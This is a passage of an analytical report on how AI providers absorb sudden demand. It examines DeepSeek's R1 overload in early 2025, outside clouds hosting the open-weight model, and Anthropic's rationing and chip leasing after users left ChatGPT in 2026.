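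On 12 July Willison reported that Anthropic had extended the deadline to 19 July. He recalled that the company had originally set the limits because it wanted a better idea of demand and available computing power before committing itself. Around the same time OpenAI, which had just released GPT-5.6 Sol, announced that it was temporarily removing the five-hour usage limit for its Plus, Business and Pro subscribers. Its coding and work products had reached 6 million active users. From 20 July Anthropic included Fable 5 permanently in its more expensive plans, still at half the weekly limit, and kept it on credits for the cheaper ones. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), Willison attributed the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol and wondered whether Anthropic would have to reduce its training work to free up chips.

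That last possibility matters for estimates of spare capacity. Companies that train models have many accelerators that don't normally answer requests, and they can reassign some of them if they are willing to delay the next model. Competition apparently led Anthropic to find capacity it had been unwilling to promise in June. It may have moved chips from training or added new ones, or demand for Fable 5 may have been lower than it had feared.

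The limits would have mattered a great deal if the government had instead ordered OpenAI to withdraw its leading model in early July. Users who wanted the closest equivalent would have gone to Fable 5, which Anthropic was already restricting for its own subscribers after being short of computing capacity that spring. They could have had Opus 4.8 sooner. A provider's spare capacity differs from model to model and is likely to be smallest for its newest and largest one, which people who have just lost a leading model will want first.

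## DeepSeek, January and February 2025: a rush that one provider could not serve

On 20 January 2025, about seventeen months before the order against Fable 5, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that drew more demand than the company could serve. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought thousands of GPUs, spun DeepSeek off in 2023 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *DeepSeek Debates*, 2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests and cost developers over 90% less per output token, and the public could use it free in DeepSeek's app. Its weights were open, so other companies could run it on their own chips, and within about two weeks several of the largest cloud companies were doing so.

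### A month of strain

Interest in R1 built up for a week and then surged. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store, and on Monday 27 January large technology stocks lost about $1 trillion. Earlier that day, DeepSeek's API, through which developers' programs send requests, had failed for about four hours. IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025) includes a message from 2:21pm Beijing time saying that the API for V3, the general-purpose model underlying R1, was working again.

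By 9:33pm the website and the API were both having problems. DeepSeek (2025) opened an incident on its status page and did not close it until the afternoon of 8 February. Three minutes after opening the first incident, it opened another, which lasted until 26 February according to a second IsDown page of that title. The two incidents cover almost thirty days, but the service worked for much of that time. DeepSeek reported fixes on 28 January, 31 January and 1 February. Baptista (2026) notes in *China's DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise* that the chat website had no major outage longer than two hours in this period. Developers had longer interruptions, with day-long API outages on consecutive days in late January.

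DeepSeek first rationed access by limiting registration, for a time accepting only Chinese phone numbers, though existing users could still log in, as The Digital Insider's *DeepSeek restricts sign-ups amid ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* reported. On 6 February it stopped developers from adding money to their API accounts. Its notice, quoted in Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*, cited "current server resource constraints" and said that existing balances remained usable. Developers could therefore keep using the API, but only up to the amount they had already paid for.

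Two days later DeepSeek raised the price of V3's output about fourfold, to $1.10 per million tokens. Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge* attributes the increase to the surge in demand, though a promotional price has to end eventually. By one count the chatbot had reached 21 million daily users, and many still got a message that the servers were too busy. DeepSeek resumed top-ups on 25 February, but the servers would still be strained in the daytime, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Resumes Allowing AI Access Following Capacity Shortages*, which cites Bloomberg.

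### Attacks and overload

When DeepSeek limited registration, it blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and did not mention a shortage of chips. It did not answer questions about where the attacks came from, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*.

Two security groups independently detected attacks on DeepSeek. *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), by the Chinese security firm NSFOCUS, gives times for several denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a service with junk traffic. NSFOCUS detected three waves against the API on 25, 26 and 27 January, which lasted 35 minutes on average, and two against the chat service on 20 and 25 January, which averaged over an hour. Two more waves on 28 January averaged over half an hour. In total, the attacks lasted roughly five hours over nine days. Another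 security lab, XLab, saw two waves from networks of hijacked devices in the early hours of 30 January, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*.

The times of these attacks do not match the failures well. The API outage on 27 January ran from about 10:20am to 2:21pm, but the nearest waves NSFOCUS recorded against the API began at 1:12pm on 26 January and 6:09pm on 27 January. The long incident opened at 9:33pm, more than three hours after the evening wave began. NSFOCUS could not have seen every attack, so attacks may still have caused either failure. But its records give little support to the idea that attacks alone brought the service down.

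Limiting registration is also an odd defence against junk traffic, because an attacker can flood a server without an account. It would stop someone from creating fake accounts in bulk, and it would reduce ordinary load whether or not there was an attack. In its February notices, DeepSeek cited only server resources and work to "optimize the system". Attacks probably made the service worse for some hours in late January, but the weeks of trouble that followed look like overload from ordinary demand.

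### What the service ran on

DeepSeek then published unusually detailed figures for its website, app and API over one day, from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February, Beijing time. That day began about 26 hours after the company closed its second long incident. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* reproduces the figures. The service ran on servers, called nodes, with eight H800 GPUs each. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It has the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips, so each counts as about one H100-equivalent.

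| | Published | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes at peak | 278 | 2,224 GPUs |
| Nodes on average | 226.75 | 1,814 GPUs |
| Peak nodes divided by average nodes | | 1.23 |
| Input tokens | 608 billion | 7.04 million per second |
| Input tokens found in the cache | 342 billion (56.3%) | 266 billion left to process |
| Output tokens | 168 billion | 1.94 million per second |
| All tokens per GPU per day | | 0.43 billion |

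DeepSeek, one of the most popular AI services in the world, ran on about 2,200 GPUs at its busiest. Each answer appeared at 20 to 22 tokens per second, so the GPUs were generating about 93,000 answers at once, on average.

The figure of 0.43 billion tokens per GPU per day overstates the work, because 44% of those tokens were input that DeepSeek had already processed and stored. Output is a better guide to the number of chips needed. DeepSeek produced about 1,070 output tokens per second per GPU, averaged over all the GPUs in the service, which is nearly eight times the 140 that Du and colleagues assume for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s. At DeepSeek's rate, which already accounts for idle capacity in a working fleet, the earlier sizing example needs about 1,900 chips instead of 17,100.

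Much of the difference comes from scale. V3 and R1 divide most of their parameters into "experts", 256 in each layer, and each token uses only eight per layer. A batch of 256 tokens therefore gives each expert an average of eight tokens, which is too few to make good use of a GPU. DeepSeek spread the experts over many GPUs and pooled the requests arriving at all of them, so that each expert had a large batch. It used groups of 32 GPUs to process prompts and groups of 144 to generate answers. An organisation that hosts the model on ten or twenty GPUs can't copy this arrangement, and will need many more GPUs than DeepSeek to serve the same traffic.

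DeepSeek also reported throughput of 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, and 14,800 output tokens per second. These figures are per node in DeepSeek's *Open Infra Index*, but the DeepSeek AI Insights text gives them per GPU. The daily totals confirm the per-node figures, because at those rates the input would occupy 95 nodes and the output 131, for a total within one node of the published average node count.

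This split allows a rough estimate of how much more computing capacity the service would have needed without its cache. If another company had taken over the whole service with empty caches, it would have had to process all 608 billion input tokens instead of 266 billion. Assuming that cached tokens require almost no computation, processing prompts would have taken about 218 nodes and the whole service about 350, 54% more than it used. The extra load would have fallen as the new caches filled. It is also much smaller than it would be for the agent platform described earlier, where nearly all of a typical request was already cached.

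The ratio of 1.23 describes the number of nodes DeepSeek assigned to the service, which only approximates demand. In the daytime the company put all its available nodes on inference, so any demand beyond their capacity would have led to slow answers or "busy" messages instead of a higher node count. Two days earlier, DeepSeek had still expected daytime strain. The true peak-to-mean ratio of demand could therefore have been higher, perhaps close to the 1.7 of the Azure chat service. On the other hand, DeepSeek had topped the download rankings in more than 140 markets, and users in different time zones would have smoothed out the load.

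### The chips that went to research at night

When traffic fell at night, DeepSeek moved nodes from inference to research and training. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, another copy of DeepSeek's text, describes the same routine. Compared with running all 278 nodes for inference around the clock, moving them freed an average of 51 nodes, equivalent to about 410 GPUs working full-time on research.

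A provider with a fixed fleet has room for a withdrawn model's users during quiet hours, as the share rule showed. DeepSeek already used much of that capacity for research, so serving extra traffic at 3am would have meant taking nodes away from that work. It could have done so, since it moved nodes back to inference every morning. The difference between day and night traffic can therefore overstate a company's spare capacity if the company also trains models on the same chips.

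DeepSeek may have had a much larger reserve than the nodes it switched each day. Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including some 10,000 H800s, for trading, inference, training and research. If that is right, the service used 4% of those GPUs at its peak, or 22% of the H800s. These are outside estimates, and the chips were in several places, so not all of them would have been easy to use for R1. But even if the true total was only a fifth as large, most of the chips were being used for other work while DeepSeek was refusing payments from developers.

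Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek Debrief*, argue that DeepSeek chose to serve users slowly. In their account, it cared little about earning money from users and wanted to keep as much computing power as possible for research. It therefore processed requests in very large batches on its inference GPUs, which lowered the cost per token but slowed each answer. US export controls made the trade-off harder by limiting how many chips it could buy. A rival in this position may be technically able to take in another company's users but decline to do so.

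### The same model on other companies' chips

Other companies began offering R1 within days of the rush. On 29 January, Microsoft announced in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025) that the model was available on its Azure cloud and on GitHub, its platform for programmers. Huawei and Tencent followed that weekend, according to Global Times' *Tencent Cloud becomes the latest Chinese tech company to incorporate DeepSeek* (2025). More companies joined on 3 and 4 February, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Launch DeepSeek Models via Cloud Platforms*. Tech Wire Asia's *Alibaba follows Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei in adopting DeepSeek AI* (2025) shows that Amazon had joined by 7 February.

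| Host | Available from | Days after R1's release |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 29 January | 9 |
| Huawei | 1 February | 12 |
| Tencent | 2 February | 13 |
| Baidu and Alibaba | 3 February | 14 |
| ByteDance | 4 February | 15 |
| Amazon | by 7 February | at most 18 |

When DeepSeek stopped accepting top-ups on 6 February, developers could get its models from at least six other large companies. Loading the model takes only minutes, so these hosts spent most of the nine to fifteen days deciding to offer R1 and turning it into a product. Most of them probably didn't start serious work until the rush made the demand obvious. They already had chips, billing systems and customers under contract, and a company without those would have taken longer.

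The hosts had a commercial reason to hurry. Victor's *Eyeing Higher Margins, AWS and Other Cloud Providers Embrace DeepSeek* describes American cloud companies that wanted to boost their server rental businesses. DeepSeek's own figures suggest that hosting could be profitable. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, its GPUs cost $87,072 for the day, while the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027 if everyone had paid R1's list price. DeepSeek earned far less because V3 was cheaper, many people used the service free, and it gave discounts at night. A cloud company that charged for every token could keep more of the difference if it ran the model nearly as efficiently.

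At first, most other hosts probably could not serve the model as efficiently as DeepSeek. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (SGLang Team, May 2025) describes running DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s with SGLang, a free program for serving models. The team used several components that DeepSeek had released and, like DeepSeek, assigned prompts and answers to separate groups of GPUs. This setup produced up to five times as much output as the same chips did with a simpler method of dividing the model among GPUs. As far as the team knew, it was the first open-source system to come close to DeepSeek's throughput at large scale. In February, hosts that relied on public software may therefore have needed several times as many GPUs as DeepSeek for the same traffic, though large clouds may have had better private software.

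Even so, the hardware needed was modest by industry standards. A provider with a fifth of DeepSeek's efficiency would have needed about 11,000 GPUs to copy its entire service. Analysts estimated that in 2024 Nvidia shipped around a million H20s, the main chip it could still legally sell to China.

Prices in early February suggest that the Chinese clouds had spare capacity. Sixth Tone's *Seek and Deploy* reported that Baidu was offering DeepSeek's models at discounts of up to 80%, with a two-week free trial. A company with no spare chips has little reason to discount so heavily, although it might accept some strain to win customers. Huawei was promoting its own accelerators for running the models, so some of the overflow could go to non-Nvidia chips.

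The spare capacity did not last, or at least cloud providers expected to need more. By 25 February, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had "significantly increased" their orders for H20s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models*. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first quarter, compared with an estimated $12 billion of H20 sales in all of 2024. Fear of tighter US export controls may have contributed, though Reuters' sources named DeepSeek as the reason. Smaller companies in healthcare and education were also buying servers with DeepSeek's models installed, an early case of self-hosting on a noticeable scale. The newly ordered chips could not have helped much in the first weeks of the rush.

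By July, many developers normally used DeepSeek's models through other companies. Zhou and colleagues found that use of R1 and V3 on those companies' servers had grown nearly twentyfold since R1's release, and that the share DeepSeek itself served was falling every month. Developers had good reasons to leave DeepSeek's own service. Microsoft charged 2.5 times as much but began its answers 25 seconds sooner, and some hosts that charged the same price as DeepSeek could handle prompts more than 2.5 times as long.

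These usage figures come from OpenRouter, so they mostly reflect developers. They also miss most usage in China, where Tencent, Alibaba and the others had their largest customer bases, so the outside hosts' share of all R1 traffic remains uncertain. Developers could switch hosts most easily, by pointing their programs at a new address. Users of DeepSeek's app had to find another app that offered R1 or keep trying DeepSeek's.

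### Rental prices

A sudden demand for chips should raise the price of renting them, and for a short time it did. At the end of January, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel and colleagues) reported tangible effects on the prices of the H100 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. In March, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) said that H200 prices had briefly stabilised and even risen before their longer decline continued.

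The H200's extra memory probably explains why it stood out. At one byte per parameter, R1's 671 billion parameters don't fit into the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100s, but they fit comfortably on eight H200s. Companies that wanted to run R1 on a single server would have looked for H200s first.

The brief rise fits a market with plenty of supply. In March 2025, more than a hundred companies were renting out GPUs, and buyers had more bargaining power than sellers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were also lowering the value of older ones. By one calculation, an H100 would have to rent for $0.98 an hour to compete with a Blackwell system at $2.20 per GPU. DeepSeek's overflow therefore reached other hosts when chips were easy to rent. That had changed by the spring of 2026, when SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described customers competing fiercely for them.

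### New demand and displaced demand

Someone who got a "busy" message from DeepSeek in February 2025 could go back to ChatGPT or whatever they had used in December, and those services still had all their chips. The demand that DeepSeek couldn't meet did not have to be met elsewhere. A withdrawal is different because people lose a model they already rely on and need another to finish their work.

Demand driven by curiosity also fades faster than demand from work. By July, visits to DeepSeek's website were below their level at R1's release, while visits to the other leading AI services had grown. Demand displaced from a well-established model would probably be steadier, so a service that took it in could not count on much of it disappearing within a few months.

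R1 is a favourable case because its weights were public, so Microsoft and Tencent could take DeepSeek's overflow by running the same model. If Anthropic had run out of chips for Fable 5, only a company to which it had given the weights could have helped, and users elsewhere would have had to accept a different model. The R1 case does suggest that large cloud companies can start serving an open-weight model in sudden demand in one to two weeks, when they have free chips and customers are already asking for it.

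Public weights also make a model much harder to withdraw. During the rush, Italy's data protection regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and asked the government to block the app. Neither measure removed R1 from Microsoft's servers or from the computers of anyone who had downloaded it. A government that considered the model itself dangerous would have had to act against each host separately, and the spare capacity that kept R1 available during the rush would have made it harder to withdraw.

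### DeepSeek's service since then

All but one of DeepSeek's later failures were much shorter than the trouble of early 2025. The website and API were unavailable for 35 minutes on 16 December 2025 (Pingoru, *DeepSeek incident*, 2025) and performed poorly for 78 minutes on 6 February 2026 (Pingoru, *DeepSeek incident*, 2026).

The exception came in late March 2026. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Outage Lasts Over Seven Hours, Raises Reliability Questions* describes a first fault at 9:35pm on 29 March, which DeepSeek marked as resolved about two hours later. The chatbot went down again early on 30 March and stayed down for 7 hours and 13 minutes, until 10:33am Beijing time. It was the longest outage since R1 made the company famous, and DeepSeek gave no reason.

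Overload seems an unlikely cause of the long outage, which began at about 3:20am Beijing time, when DeepSeek's traffic is normally low. If the company still moved nodes to research at night, it had less serving capacity at that hour, but it could have moved them back well within seven hours.

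## Claude, March 2026: users leaving ChatGPT for a smaller provider

People who couldn't get into DeepSeek in early 2025 could go back to the service they had used before. About a year later, users angry with OpenAI left ChatGPT, and many of them moved to Claude, Anthropic's much smaller service. No model had been withdrawn, since ChatGPT kept running, but the newcomers brought their regular questions and work, and Anthropic had to find the computing capacity to serve them within days.

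### How many people moved

Users left ChatGPT for Claude because of a dispute over military AI. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and designated it a supply chain risk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the next day.

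The most widely quoted figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday 27 February to Saturday 28 February. Over the four days to 3 March, they averaged about three times their level of the previous month. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. On Monday 2 March, they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

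These are growth rates, and Sensor Tower did not publish the underlying user numbers. ChatGPT's US daily users were down only 2% from the week before, and its worldwide daily users rose 3% that Monday. But its mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Lee's daily figures imply that Claude's US audience actually grew by about 27% from Friday to Sunday.

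The departing users also did not spread across other services as the share rule assumes. On the Saturday when Claude's downloads rose by half, Google Gemini's rose about 9%, compared with a usual 2%. People were leaving over a political question on which Anthropic had taken the opposite side from OpenAI. Users of a withdrawn model would choose a replacement for different reasons, such as quality or price.

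A second well-known figure comes from Mike Krieger, an Anthropic executive, who posted on X that more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude is adding over a million new users every day* reported. The figure counts new accounts, including those of people who tried Claude once or had never used ChatGPT. Still, the Claude app had about 20 million monthly users at the end of February by one outside estimate, so three weeks of sign-ups at that pace would have matched its existing audience.

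There is little evidence on how many users stayed with Claude. Panto, a software vendor that compiles statistics, lists 838 million visits to Claude's website in April and 953 million in May. The two figures come from different measurement firms, so the increase may not be real, but traffic clearly had not collapsed after news coverage faded.

### The outage of 2 March

Claude had an outage that Monday, just as its downloads overtook ChatGPT's. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reports that Anthropic attributed the outage to unprecedented demand, and puts the first problems at about 5am Eastern Time. Complaints peaked shortly after 6am. Anthropic posted its first notice at 11:49 UTC (6:49am Eastern), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026), which adds that most people saw errors when they tried to log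 in. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026) reports that the outage lasted about four hours and mainly affected the website and login system.

Logins run on ordinary servers and databases and hardly use accelerators, so a rush of new users can disable a service that still has spare accelerator capacity. Tom's Guide reported that the API and business customers' integrations mostly kept working, which fits this explanation because programs that use the API don't go through the login page.

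Two faults later in the day affected the API as well as the website and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) records a fault in the company's leading model from 14:35 to 15:50 UTC, and a second notice with the same title records another from 16:50 to 17:55. Anthropic gave no cause for either, but a shortage of chips is plausible because both occurred between 6:30 and 10am Pacific Time, within the hours that the company later restricted.

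Claude had more outages that month, and at least one was not caused by demand. Anthropic traced higher error rates on 26 and 27 March to a network fault that disrupted communication between parts of its serving system, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026).

### Moving work out of the busy hours

Most Claude users have two allowances, one for each five-hour session and one for the week. Anthropic used the session allowance to move work to quieter times.

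From 13 to 28 March, Anthropic doubled the session allowance for users on Free, Pro, Max and Team plans, except between 5am and 11am Pacific Time on weekdays (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). The extra use did not count towards the weekly allowance. Anthropic called this a small thank-you to its users (Engadget, *Anthropic is doubling Claude's usage limits during off-peak hours*, 2026). The offer suggests that many of the company's chips were underused outside those six hours, because a company short of capacity all day would be unlikely to give it away.

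From 26 March, free, Pro and Max users ran through their session allowance faster during the same weekday hours, but their weekly allowance did not change. Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, announced the change on X and said it was meant "to manage growing demand for Claude", according to The Independent's *Anthropic throttles Claude as demand for ChatGPT rival surges* (2026). About 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) compared his advice to run heavy background jobs at other times with a power company asking households to save electricity.

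The comparison is apt because both kinds of company need enough equipment for the busiest hour. Suppose a fleet is 90% used during the 30 restricted hours of the week, which is above the 85% safe maximum, and 60% used on average during the other 138. If users move a tenth of their peak work to other times, utilisation falls to 81% in the restricted hours and rises only to 62% in the rest, because the moved work spreads over more than four times as many hours. The peak-to-mean ratio drops from 1.38 to 1.24. The operator regains some spare capacity at peak times without buying more chips, and the fleet still does the same amount of work each week.

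At Anthropic's rate of growth, the relief from shifting work to quiet hours would not have lasted long. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about 49% a month. If computing load had grown as fast, the fleet in the example would have been back at 90% after eight days. Revenue is an imperfect guide to load, but even at half that rate the relief would have lasted little more than two weeks. Once the quiet hours were full, the operator could not have gained more room by shifting work.

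Anthropic never published how much work moved. The 7% figure understates the effect if, as is likely, the people who hit the limits were the heaviest users. When the company introduced earlier limits in August 2025, it mentioned one subscriber on a $200 plan who had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model use. But the March promotion encouraged some extra use as well as moving existing use, and extra use at night does not reduce daytime demand.

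### Who paid for the headroom

Pro subscribers, who pay $20 a month, lost the most. Only about 2% of subscribers on the largest individual plan, Max 20x, would notice a difference, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb. The announcement did not mention Team or Enterprise plans or the API, so businesses kept their normal service all day. A provider has good reason to protect businesses, because API customers pay for every token, while flat-fee subscribers pay the same amount no matter when they use the service.

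The effect of the restricted hours also depended on where users lived. The hours run from 8am to 2pm in New York and noon to 6pm in London, a large part of the working day in both cities. In California they end at 11am, and in Tokyo they fall late in the evening. Europe and the eastern United States are both at work during these hours, while people elsewhere could often avoid them without changing their habits.

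The people who had just left ChatGPT were mostly individuals, who would have joined on the free or Pro plans and so shared the lowest priority with existing subscribers. Users displaced by a model's withdrawal would probably face the same order of priority. A company whose software calls a model through the API could pay for access, while someone who had used the withdrawn model through a chat app would have to wait.

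Some subscribers lost more usage than the policy was meant to take away. Even before the announcement, a few reported that their usage meters had jumped from 52% to 91% within minutes. Shihipar thought some of the extreme cases might be bugs, and suspected that people were resuming long conversations that were no longer in the cache. A faulty update released on 26 March also used up allowances too quickly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). User complaints are therefore a poor measure of how strict the new limits were.

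Other changes that spring in effect rationed computing capacity, whatever their purpose. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default for how much Claude Code reasoned before answering. The company said it wanted faster responses, and later called the change a mistake. Less reasoning uses fewer tokens per task and so needs fewer chips, but it also made the code worse. In April Anthropic tested removing Claude Code from the Pro plan for about 2% of new subscribers. Businesses had escaped the peak-hour limits, but a few weeks later Anthropic moved them towards paying for what they used, according to The Information. One analyst thought heavy users' bills could triple.

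Anthropic denies deliberately degrading its models, and Nolan's article attributes the decline in Claude Code to specific technical faults. The API had none of these faults and was again the least affected.

### How much of the load the switchers caused

The Independent linked the new limits to the Pentagon dispute, which fits the sequence of events, but Claude was growing quickly for other reasons. The Letter Two also lists Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, Claude Code, and Cowork, an agent for office work.

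Some of the consumer growth came before OpenAI's deal. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January and, judging from Lee's figures, had climbed into the twenties by 22 February. An analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers found record growth in paying subscribers, which was especially strong between January and February, according to The Free Press Journal (2026).

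A rough calculation suggests that the switchers brought in little of the new revenue. Suppose that a million people a day joined for 30 days, all from ChatGPT, and that they were as likely to pay as ChatGPT's users. OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users in April, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. At $20 a month, the newcomers would have added about $400 million to Anthropic's annualised revenue. That is about 2% of the $21 billion increase that quarter, even on assumptions that favour a high figure.

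Free users use computing power but bring in no revenue, so the switchers may have accounted for a larger share of the extra load than of revenue, though their share of the load was probably still modest. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI told investors Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. With nearly three quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity but a sixtieth of its mobile audience, Anthropic must have been using most of its chips for something other than chats in an app.

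The restricted hours also suggest that work was the main source of pressure on capacity. People also chat with an app in the evening and at weekends, but Anthropic restricted use only on weekdays, and Shihipar's advice concerned background jobs that use many tokens. When the company later eased its limits, it started with Claude Code. Most likely, people leaving ChatGPT overwhelmed the login system on 2 March, and coding agents and business customers used up most of the spare chips in the following weeks. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to confirm this.

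The case is therefore much better evidence of how quickly a provider can get more chips when it runs short than of how it copes with another provider's users. How quickly it can get chips depends little on where the demand came from.

### Sixty-seven days to the first relief

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Login outage and errors on Opus 4.6 | 2 |
| 13 March | Anthropic doubles off-peak session allowances | 13 |
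| 26 March | Session allowances run down faster at peak hours | 26 |
| April | Expanded deals with Amazon and Google; CoreWeave becomes a supplier | 32–61 |
| 6 May | Anthropic announces the Colossus 1 lease and eases several limits | 67 |
| 13 May | Claude Code's weekly allowance rises by 50% | 74 |
| End of May or early June | Anthropic's target for access to all of Colossus 1 | about 92–98 |
| June | More chips become available in Colossus 2 | 93–122 |
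| End of 2026 | Anthropic's target for nearly 1 gigawatt of new Amazon capacity | 306 |
| 2027 | Capacity from the April deal with Google begins to arrive | 307 or more |

The April deals were large, but most of the hardware was months away. Anthropic got capacity sooner by leasing the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* promised access to more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or at most 30% of what it thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

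This was quick because the data centre already existed and its owner could spare it. Musk said that his company had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. If his company had still needed the site, Anthropic would have had to look for many smaller blocks of chips in a tight rental market. The research firm IDC (2026) took Anthropic's choice of supplier as a sign that specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave could not fully meet the needs of the largest AI companies.

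Anthropic's announcement gives no date for when the leased chips started answering requests. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Willison (2026), describes capacity "ramping in May and June 2026 at a reduced fee". Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would add chips in Colossus 2 throughout June, according to Techopedia. Leased capacity therefore probably began serving users in May, nine to thirteen weeks after the surge, and was still growing in June.

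Anthropic eased its usage limits before all the leased Colossus chips were running. On 6 May it doubled Claude Code's five-hour allowance for Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise users, raised API limits for its Opus models, and ended the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for Pro and Max subscribers. That reduction had lasted 41 days. Some Colossus chips may already have been running, or Anthropic may have been confident enough of their arrival to run closer to full capacity for a few weeks. The company also credited its other recent deals, so the timing doesn't prove that leased chips were in use that day.

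The people who had been worst affected benefited most. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the lease was intended to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers. Free users don't have Claude Code, so the changes to it didn't help them. Anthropic then temporarily raised weekly allowances by half from 13 May (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026) and doubled Cowork's session allowance from 5 June (*Claude Cowork June-August 2026 usage promotion*, 2026).

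None of this ended the shortage. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by about half between the end of March and May, which in percentage terms was more than Colossus 1 could have added to its computing power. In June the company still had too few chips to promise subscribers lasting access to Fable 5.

When a model is withdrawn suddenly, displaced users reach other services within hours, but adding capacity can take months. After the outage, Anthropic took 24 days to impose peak-hour limits, though it could surely have done so faster in an emergency, and more than two months to obtain a large block of chips. Until new chips arrive, a provider has only its existing spare capacity and whatever it can free up by rationing.

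### The price of chips at short notice

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the lease costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The fee covers Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If it covered only Colossus 1, it would come to about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, nearly three times the $2 that DeepSeek used in its accounts a year earlier. The true rate is lower because of the Colossus 2 capacity, but Epoch AI still suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

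Anthropic's later accounts show that computing capacity is more expensive at short notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examined the company's updated filing for its stock market listing. In the third quarter, Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. Spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48 cents to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic could afford this because its revenue was growing fast. A smaller provider might prefer to turn displaced users away, since many of them would be on free plans.

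A provider can also lose capacity that it leases. Either side may end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, although Cape Fear Advisors says that initial periods rule this out before January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX develops models that compete with Claude, and if it wanted its chips back, Anthropic would have about three months to replace them, roughly the time it took to get them.

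### OpenAI's criticism and its own spare capacity

OpenAI blamed Anthropic for the shortage. In an internal memo in April, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computing power and was "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve" than its competitors. Both companies were preparing to go public, and the memo was partly a sales pitch. Dresser also described demand from OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon as "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026).

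Anthropic declined to answer CNBC's questions about the memo. Later that month it told Fortune that demand had grown at an unprecedented rate and that its infrastructure "has been stretched to meet it, particularly at peak hours". It added that computing power was scarce across the industry and that its deals with Amazon and Google would bring significant new capacity in the coming months.

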